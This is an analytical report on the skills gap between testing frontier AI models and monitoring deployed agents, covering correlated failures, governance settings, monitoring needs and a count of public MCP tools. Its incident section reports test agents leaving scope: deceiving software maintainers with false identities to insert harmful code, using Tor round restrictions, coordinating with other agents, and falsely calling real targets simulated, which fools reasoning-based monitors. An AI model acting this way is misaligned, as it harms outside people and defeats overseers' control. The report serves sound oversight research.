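# The skills gap between testing frontier AI models and monitoring deployed AI agents

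## Testing one model and watching many agents

Since 2023, a number of governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI models. Britain opened its own, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These evaluation institutes mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They usually test one model at a time, and much of their work is pre-release evaluation, which measures a model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. AISI describes itself as a research organisation and reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. A supervisor, by contrast, is a public authority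 that continuously watches firms or a market and can demand information or action.

The models that these institutes test are increasingly deployed as agents. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the research body Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, reads the result and plans again. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. One company, the developer, trains the model. Another, the deployer, puts an agent built on that model into use, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard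 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers one or more of these tools. The agent ecosystem consists of all deployed agents and the tools, platforms, companies and people they interact with.

In mid-2026, deployed AI agents were still fairly loosely connected. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that the two common patterns were assistants for a company's own staff, especially for programming, and narrowly restricted agents that answer customers or process documents. Few companies deliberately connected agents across business functions. But agents already interact indirectly through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents have begun to use services built for human customers.

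### How agents that pass their tests fail together

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that most safety methods assume a single system, and that the established properties of individual agents do not necessarily predict how a group of them will behave. It gives the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent gathers news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a coordinator assembles the result. A capability test on any one of the four would not show what the group can do.

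Harm can arise in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a market, for insurance or household energy, in which many buyers leave the shopping to agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price, the agents move to the next cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The market becomes unstable even though every agent has done its job of finding the lowest price.

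In other cases, one agent makes a mistake and it spreads to others. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, places agents built on models from several companies in a shared digital workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

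*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) recounts that "systemic risk" originally meant the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Applied to agents, it is the risk that a failure spreads or repeats across the whole system, beyond a single company or agent.

### A worked example

A little probability theory shows how much a test of one agent leaves open. Suppose that N agents are at work and that each fails on a given day with probability p. Suppose also that the failures of any two agents have correlation r, which is 0 when one agent's failure carries no information about the other's and 1 when the two always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np, and r does not enter into it. The variance, a measure of spread, does depend on r. It adds up N terms of p(1 − p), one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of rp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair, which gives:

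Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about 10 failures are expected per day, whatever the correlation r between their failures. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 20 failures would be unusual. If r is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 55. One pattern that fits these numbers is 30 days with no failures and one day on which about 300 agents fail together. A tester who ran a single agent through thousands of independent trials would find a failure rate of about 1% whether r was 0 or 0.3.

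The benefit of using different models also depends on how many models share the market, in what proportions, and how alike they are. If the 1,000 agents are split equally among ten models, with r still 0.3 between agents on the same model and 0 between agents on different ones, the standard deviation falls from 55 to about 17. If r between agents on different models is even 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 35.

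Language models make rather similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of some 350 models on public leaderboards. Its main result, as Reid and colleagues report it, is that two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On one of the test sets, chance alone would have produced agreement a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and higher again between more accurate models. In a benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

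Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, a task closer to agents' work than multiple-choice questions. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value, then correlated what remained across models. Their algebra is equivalent to that of the worked example. As the number of agents grows, the variance of their average behaviour falls only to a floor set by the correlation. They measured this floor at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of such models would keep about half the variance of one. The correlation rose with the models' general capability. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no significant effect of a shared developer, though with 21 pairs of models they could easily have missed one.

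Correlated behaviour sometimes helped in the simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, replacing random traders with agents brought prices closer to true value. When every agent read the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline at full participation. The effect therefore depends on what the agents are all reading at the time, so testing the model beforehand cannot show whether their agreement will help or harm.

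The r of 0.3 in the worked example is only an illustration, and none of these figures is a value for it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, build a mathematical theory of systemic risk from fleets of agents on a shared model. They say the central open problem is calibrating the theory with deployment and market data. A testing institute could supply part of the answer by giving several models the same scenarios and estimating how often they fail together, much as Kim and colleagues did from leaderboard answers. But it cannot learn in a laboratory how many agents run on each model, or which agents depend on which others.

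### Three settings, and who can see what

Who holds that information depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent in the system, as with a company's internal help desk or its coding assistants. The organisation can log each instruction, tool call and handoff, and it can test the whole system in a closed environment before launch. Monitoring is still difficult because agents act faster than reviewers can read, and the reasoning behind one decision may be scattered across several agents' records. A system can also stop being under singular governance without anyone choosing this. If a customer sends an agent to a help desk designed for humans, the system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

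In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. Examples include online marketplaces with competing pricing agents and a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks pooled fraud patterns without pooling customer data. Each participant sees its own agents and very little of anyone else's. It cannot inspect a counterparty's configuration, and it learns which model the counterparty runs on only if the rules require disclosure. A platform operator can monitor agents across participants if the shared rules give it the data and the task. Otherwise, there is what Reid and colleagues call a population-scale monitoring gap, in which every company has full sight of its own agents but none can see the pattern they form together.

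No one governs an open environment as a whole. Agents interact over public infrastructure, and a deployer may not know who is responsible for a counterparty, or even whether it is an agent or a person. Some participants adopt common standards for identity and reputation, but no one can require the rest to do so. Because there is no central platform between the participants, no one observes their interactions by default.

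This scheme sorts systems of agents that interact with one another, so it misses a risk common to all three settings. A thousand companies may each govern their own agents well while all relying on the same model. A fault in that model would affect all of them on the same day, even if their agents never contact one another. Each company would see a local problem in its logs. The model's developer can see more, but only among its own customers.

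### What monitoring needs

The gaps in the worked example point to four requirements, each of which answers a different question.

Telemetry from many deployers comes first. Deployment telemetry is the records that running systems produce automatically, such as which tools an agent called, when, and with what result. It shows how many agents are running, on which models, and how often they fail in real use. One company's records are enough to calculate its own failure rate, but measuring market shares and joint failures requires matching records from many companies, which need common clocks and a common way of naming models and agents.

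Trading-style surveillance is used to detect whether many agents are doing the same thing now, and whether their combined action is disturbing the market or resource they share. It is modelled on financial market surveillance, in which analysts monitor orders and trades for abuse or instability. (In EU product law, "market surveillance" means checking products already on sale.) Analysts establish what normal activity looks like, set thresholds and investigate departures from the norm. For agents, Reid and colleagues suggest watching for synchronised price changes and mass switching between sellers, with automatic pauses when a measure passes its limit. Monitoring has to be continuous because the correlation between agents, r, can change. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents that defer more to one another under stress become correlated even without a common shock, so an estimate from quiet months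 would be too low during stress.

Network analysis is the study of how agents, tools and providers are connected and how far behaviour or failure spreads through those connections. It represents them as points and their dependencies as lines. The formula above treats every pair of agents alike, but in practice an MCP server that 500 agents call matters far more than one that three agents call. The shape of the network also determines whether a failure dies out. Nagaraj and Lee derive a threshold for contagion. Roughly, if each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average, the outbreak fades, and above that point it can spread through a large part of the fleet. Tomašev and colleagues propose using the same kind of map to spot stable clusters of agents that together acquire abilities none of them has alone.

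Economics is needed to explain the pattern and predict the effects of an intervention. Suppose pricing agents in a marketplace all settle on high prices. They may face the same costs, or each may have found that undercutting brings retaliation and is unprofitable. The second case is tacit collusion, and a search of the agents' communications would not reveal it because they exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms (older software, without language models). An economist asks what each party gains from its behaviour, who loses from it, and whether a new rule would change the behaviour or only move it elsewhere. Financial authorities have people trained in such questions, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic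 AI* (2026) observes that the authorities' tools against systemic risk focus on human failure rather than failures that emerge between agents.

Pre-release evaluation remains useful alongside monitoring. It provides the best early estimate of p, and halving p halves the expected number of failures at any level of correlation. It can also reveal what a failing agent is capable of doing, which a count of failures does not show. An evaluation institute has only some of the expertise needed for monitoring. Its staff know how models behave, how to read agent records and how to design experiments, but estimating contagion across a network or distinguishing collusion from the effects of common costs requires other specialists.

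### Skill, data, legal power and a standing operation

An institute that fails to monitor an ecosystem of agents may lack any of four things, and recruitment supplies only one of them. Hiring economists and network scientists may therefore be the right response only in some cases.

| What is missing | How the lack shows | What would remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The records are available and nobody on the staff can analyse them | Hiring, training, secondments |
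| Data | Nobody recorded the events, or the records of different companies do not fit together | Logging standards, common identifiers, reporting formats |
| Legal power | The holder of the records may refuse to share them, or the authority sees a danger and cannot order anyone to act | Legislation, or binding terms of participation |
| Standing operation | Staff, records and powers exist, but nobody is watching on the day | A permanent budget, staff on duty, alert thresholds, a procedure for escalation |

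One way to tell a skills shortage from other constraints is to ask whether supplying one missing item would close the gap. In the autumn of 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. Better testers would not have shortened the interruption. The institute depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to compel them to share models, and only legislation could change that. Since even pre-release access to models from a handful of developers is fragile, an institute in the same legal position would have little claim to telemetry from thousands of deployers.

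Where one company governs all the agents, the records usually exist, and an outside authority mainly needs a legal right to see them. Where agents operate under shared rules, the records are split between the participants and the platform, so common formats matter as much as legal rights. In open environments, some of the records don't exist, and a law requiring them would not produce them until somebody builds the infrastructure for identity and logging.

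A standing operation is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook, because an institute can appear to have everything else. An evaluation ends once the staff have tested a model and written up the results, but monitoring continues day and night, and an alert is of little use if the team that could interpret it is busy with the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they regard as its most critical asset. If the same people also had to monitor agents continuously, they would have less time for testing.

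An authority needs legal power to order changes as well as to obtain information. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk created by shared dependence on one AI model, and that only limiting the dependence in advance can. Their result comes from a model that uses illustrative numbers and explicitly assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, so it is weaker where harm is slow or reversible and a monitor has time to intervene. Where the assumption holds, an authority with excellent telemetry but no power to order changes could measure the danger accurately but could not prevent it.

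## The UK AI Security Institute's tests and the July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran a routine test to compare two simulated computer networks it uses to measure how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. During the test, several agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, describes both the set-up and the failure, so the test can illustrate how the institute evaluates agents and how it monitored them.

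### From access to report

To run its tests, AISI first needs access to the models. It compared seven, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Public versions of such models usually run behind classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. Developers let AISI switch these off so that it can measure what a model could do without them. AISI negotiates this access. It reported that by the end of 2025 the British government had memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with the institute, and that the institute also had a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Reaching and keeping such agreements is a job for policy staff, whom AISI lists alongside its researchers and engineers.

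Designing the task requires computer security specialists. AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that imitate real systems. The agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. Whoever builds the range must leave a route to the goal and describe the task without revealing that route. In a number of runs in July, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, incorrectly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope.

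Engineers then give the agent its tools and confine it. AISI ran the agents on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and this kept them separate from the institute's other systems. It gave them internet access because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have it too. Much of the software for this step is reusable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework.

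An agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so testers repeat the run. In July they made 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Deciding how many runs are enough takes statistical expertise. If a model does something in 1% of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 independent runs is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance, the testers would need about 300 runs. Because every run uses computing power, AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the estimates are uncertain and stops it where they are precise. AISI also found that raising the cap on computing within each run changes the capability it measures.

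When an agent has to retrieve a piece of data, the test is scored on whether it has the data at the end. A correct answer does not prove that the agent found it by the intended route. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check what the agent did. AISI's researchers scan the transcripts with software and then examine selected passages themselves. AISI has published two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect.

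The last step is the report, which AISI can publish quickly. In spring 2026, AISI published its findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts cited the findings widely, which included a marked improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Turning such a result into advice takes people who understand both the test and a government's security concerns.

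AISI has always employed people from outside computer science. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose a professor of cognitive neuroscience to lead its work on societal impacts, with a team that included behavioural and social scientists. In 2026 the headings on AISI's blog include Engineering, Chem-Bio, Human Influence, Control (methods for containing an AI system that may misbehave) and Red Team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). No heading covers market surveillance or network analysis, although staff have studied how AI affects workers' productivity and have counted the tools available to agents.

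### Testing a whole system

The July runs tested models with a few tools attached. A deployed agent also has a memory, filters, company documents and connections to other software, and some institutes have begun to test the whole system. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) shows why testing a system can give different results from testing a model. A model on its own may invent a historical fact. The same weakness may lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, or an agent that can make payments to process the wrong refund. A tester therefore has to know the deployer's business and its rules before deciding what counts as a failure.

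The test environment has to reproduce the system around the model. Singapore AISI recommends accessing the system as an ordinary user would, restoring its memory of earlier sessions and simulating the responses of its tools and MCP servers, while keeping the test isolated from live services. Testers should score the agent's steps as well as its result. If the agent follows a fixed workflow, they can check the order of its tool calls. If it chooses its own steps, they need milestones, such as whether the right file was changed. They should also compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done.

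This widens the range of skills a testing team needs. Singapore AISI's list includes generating realistic test data, connecting to proprietary systems, handling confidential information, knowing the sector's law and bringing in experts from the sector. Supervisors already work with sector knowledge and law, so an institute that moves from testing models to testing systems comes somewhat closer to supervision. The problems Singapore AISI leaves open include analysing agents' logs reliably at scale and comparing results across deployments. Both would become more serious for anyone monitoring many deployers.

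The institutes, which belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also run joint exercises. In July 2025 AISI published one on testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore and Korea ran a bilateral exercise on agents, working on realistic test environments. AISI and its American counterpart have tested models jointly since 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models. Such exercises improve methods and let institutes check one another's work, but they do not supply records from agents that companies have already deployed.

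Pre-release testers could still contribute directly to monitoring. Singapore AISI considers monitoring after deployment essential, because a system's behaviour may shift as its users and connections change. It suggests that testers hand over sets of test cases for repeated use, and help decide how often to reassess a system and which events should trigger escalation.

### The incident of 25 to 28 July

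AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get harmful code into a public software project, during which it used false identities to deceive the project's maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

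Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence at a very hard task, their open internet access and the lack of an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. The misconfigured prompt contributed, but some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the prompt differently. Anthropic said the prompt set no specific restrictions on how the agents should use the internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026), and AISI's account agrees. But OpenAI said the prompt prohibited the internet use involved in its model's two actions, according to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (2026). The prompts may have differed between runs.

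During the incident, one agent posted messages on a public website offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, even though AISI had set up the runs as separate tests.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. That interval assumes that no run affects another. If some of the nine runs built on what earlier agents had left, the real uncertainty is larger, and the 21% partly describes a group of agents and not only the model. In terms of the previous section's worked example, the testers were estimating p for single agents while r may have been above zero. They discovered the contact between agents by reading the transcripts, so their ordinary methods could detect it, but only afterwards.

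### How AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had terminated every run and isolated the machines. Over the following days, staff reviewed every run using automated scans and expert reading.

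The response was quick, but the discovery came up to three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. The discovery was also partly luck, because the alarm was set off by an agent using Tor to get around a website's restrictions. If the agent had kept to ordinary web traffic, it might have continued for longer. AISI admitted that it had no purpose-built system for monitoring the agents live, and that such a system might have caught or stopped them earlier. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

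AISI had the data to monitor the agents, since it could reconstruct their actions from its own records. It also had the authority to intervene, since the agents were running on its own systems and it could stop them at any time. It had at least some of the skill as well. In December 2025, it published a study of monitoring systems that detect sabotage by coding agents. On 23 July 2026, two days before the first unsanctioned action, it described how its staff were stress-testing the internal monitors of frontier companies. It was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI mainly lacked a standing monitoring operation, and it had not assigned a monitor to these agents while they ran.

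Private evaluators also commonly lacked adequate controls, in one case for much longer than AISI's three days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although their instructions described a simulation without it. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026, which the company found only in August. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, which builds evaluations of this kind, likewise traces most of the problems it discovered to controls on internet access.

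Anthropic's follow-up search also suggests how the work grows with the number of agents. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. AISI's experts could examine 122 runs in days, but a body receiving records from many companies would need automated filters and AI reviewers from the start, as well as people to check how much the filters missed.

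### Two months of repairs

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing. First, it tightened controls on internet access. Staff must now justify this access, which is no longer granted by default. Second, it introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, which it had planned to use to flag or block actions outside the task. Third, it reassessed the design of the tests and their environments, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its assigned task.

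Several AISI teams worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. After the incident, the NCSC had called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear response plans, according to Jungco. AISI described the completed work as a first phase.

Testing expertise was most useful for explaining what had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem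 was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning could let a real attack pass because the agent wrote that its targets were fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they advise evaluators to treat a model's behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. A weakness that several companies' models share could also appear in many deployed agents at once. On 28 September, AISI reported that its red team had measured related behaviour in another model, GPT-6 Astra, which attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

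The incident is good evidence that expertise in testing does not automatically lead to monitoring. An AISI team ran powerful agents without live monitoring, even though researchers at the same institute studied other organisations' monitors. The incident is weaker evidence that such an institute cannot monitor. AISI's judgement about risk had gone out of date, and once it had a reason to change, it added live monitoring in about two months. Anyone who opposes giving evaluation institutes a monitoring role would have to explain why these institutes could not learn the other monitoring skills as quickly.

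Part of the explanation is that AISI ran these agents itself. It controlled the machines, recorded the runs and could end them all within an hour. This was singular governance, the easiest to monitor of the three settings in the previous section, at least until the agents reached the public internet. AISI could also suspend its most dangerous work while it built the new controls. A new body monitoring companies' agents would have to prepare while those agents kept running, and it would need the companies' records and some authority to act on them. The repairs occupied several teams for weeks, which suggests that even this limited kind of monitoring competes with testing for staff.

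On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the NCSC and AISI were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments have prepared for, and the Cabinet Office acknowledged that dealing with them would require new expertise and capabilities. This work concerns emergency response, which begins after someone has detected a problem.

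### Access by consent

In spring 2026, AISI's voluntary arrangement with developers looked secure. The Star reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and also cited the developers being American companies as a reason. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to a set of US organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly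 as possible.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

The interruption overlapped with AISI's repairs, and the White House request was still in force when the institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing. Engineers had put the new monitoring in place, but AISI could not count on receiving the newest models until the request was resolved through diplomacy. It could still publish results on models it had access to, as it did with GPT-6 Astra during those weeks. But a 17-day delay is long for an institute that had published its findings on Mythos Preview within six days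 of the model's announcement, and a pre-release test loses much of its value once a model is in use.

The episode also showed that a developer's consent may not be enough. Britain's memoranda were with the companies, whose own government could ask them to wait. Britain could have the same difficulty getting telemetry from deployed agents, since much of it would come from American developers and cloud providers.

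AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for frontier developers and wants to contribute its expertise to shared standards. Ministers have left more room for legislation. The Cabinet Office announcement said the government would explore how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime around it. In the United States, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Incident reports would give governments information they now often lack, but a company can report only what it has noticed. AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' behaviour, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case.

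## The UK institute's count of 177,000 agent tools

AISI has also tried to measure agents that other people run. In March 2026 it published *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 agent tools collected from public MCP servers. The study sorted the tools by function and estimated which ones people were installing. AISI didn't need developers' consent because the material was on public websites.

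Stein chose to study tools because they limit what an agent can do. A model may tend to make reckless trades, but an agent without a trading tool cannot place them. How long an agent works without supervision also matters, but that depends on the deployer's settings, which a public list of tools does not include. Public tools can also give early warning of wider use. A programmer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

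### From public code to categories

Stein searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a mark that users give to projects they like. Stein also took candidates from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The 73,338 candidates included duplicates, documentation and unrelated code. Stein removed the duplicates, had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each remaining entry was a real MCP server, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. This left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, and they averaged nine tools each.

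Claude then classified the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein adapted these categories from a CAISI taxonomy. Claude also judged whether each server gave access to a limited environment, such as one company's software, or to an open one, such as the web. Stein calls tools for open environments general-purpose.

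Stein used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks, to classify the work the tools supported. It lists 18,796 tasks, too many for Claude to read at once, so Claude classified each tool in three steps. It chose one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 groups within that field, and finally one of about 47 tasks within that group. A portfolio tool, for instance, might go under business and finance, then investment management, then the task of evaluating investment performance. To estimate the stakes of the work each tool supports, Stein used an O\*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer.

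Many published tools may go unused, so Stein matched the servers to monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, the standard sites for installing JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 servers, about a fifth, had a match. The figures count downloads of a whole server, so Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on it.

### Growth in tools that act

The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business and finance came second, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads.

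Stein's dating of the tools may have distorted the growth figures somewhat. The study used one snapshot of each server, taken in October 2025 for older servers and February 2026 for newer ones, and dated all of a server's tools to the day the server was created. Servers published in early 2025 and deleted that summer would be missing, which makes the counts for the early months too low. Tools added later to old servers make those same counts too high. Neither error is likely to explain a 36-fold increase.

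Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Much of the increase came from software that lets an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Stein infers that agents increasingly take potentially consequential actions in the least controlled environments, such as the open web.

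A few popular packages strongly influence these percentages. The 13 most popular servers accounted for 79% of downloads on NPM, and the top 13 on PyPI accounted for 43%. Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few of them could affect the results. The method also counts each installation as a use of every tool on the server, which adds to the uncertainty. If a browser server offers 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each installation counts as 15 uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads pages. The figures are good evidence that developers were giving agents more power to act, but weaker evidence of how often agents used it.

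If a handful of servers account for most installations, a fault or a malicious update in one of them could reach many agents at once. The concentration of downloads is the closest the study comes to network analysis, but download counts do not identify the agents that depend on each server, so they cannot show which companies would be affected.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance had more action tools than the general pattern predicted for its high stakes. That pattern was weak, though, since the fitted curve explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations. The result also depends on matching each tool to the right occupation through O\*NET's most detailed tasks, and Stein considers the matching less reliable at that level.

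Stein studied payments in more detail, using Claude to rate each server from 0 (no payment function) to 4 (direct control over payments, such as sending cryptocurrency without outside approval). The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, notes a concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions can be irreversible. Stein's text describes the 1,578 servers as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools, which could include software that only displays invoices.

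Payment servers increased about 34-fold, slightly less than the 36-fold increase in public tools over the same months. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it does not suggest that payments were growing faster than the rest of the ecosystem. A financial authority would still have reason to watch payment servers, since their number can become large even if they remain a constant share of a fast-growing ecosystem.

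Agents were also helping to write the tools. Stein searched each project's history for traces of AI coding agents, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Some developers use AI without leaving a trace, so the true share is probably higher. If agents build most new tools, the supply of tools depends less on how much time programmers have to write them.

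### Checking the model's labels

To check Claude's labels, fourteen people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning labelled samples themselves without seeing Claude's answers. Six labelled 100 servers each, and eight labelled 100 tools each. This is a harder test than the one used in some earlier research, which showed people a model's answer and asked whether it was acceptable.

| What the checkers labelled | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
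|---|---|---|
| Field of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Field of work, by tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Perception, reasoning or action, by tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| General-purpose or narrow, by server | 72% | 0.3 |
| Level of control over payments, by server | 83% | 0.42 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far the checkers agreed beyond chance. If P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (P − C)/(1 − C). It is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The correction for chance matters here because 68% of the servers are for IT work, so two people who assigned fields at random in the study's proportions would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.32 means that the trained checkers often disagreed about a server's field, so the categories are probably vague.

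Random labelling errors could not have created the rise in action tools. If Claude had, throughout the period, mislabelled 19% of action tools and labelled 19% of other tools as action tools, the errors would have pulled every monthly figure towards 50%. The measured rise from 27% to 65% would then correspond to a true rise from about 13% to 74%. Errors in a few of the most popular servers are a greater concern because they would not average out.

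Only six people took part in the check on payments, and Stein does not state how many of the servers they labelled handled payments. Payment servers made up about 8% of the full collection, so a random sample of 100 would include about eight, too few to estimate how often Claude overlooked a payment server or mistook another kind of server for one. A supervisor who wanted to act on the figure could have staff check all 1,578 payment servers by hand.

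### Private tools, actual use and contact between agents

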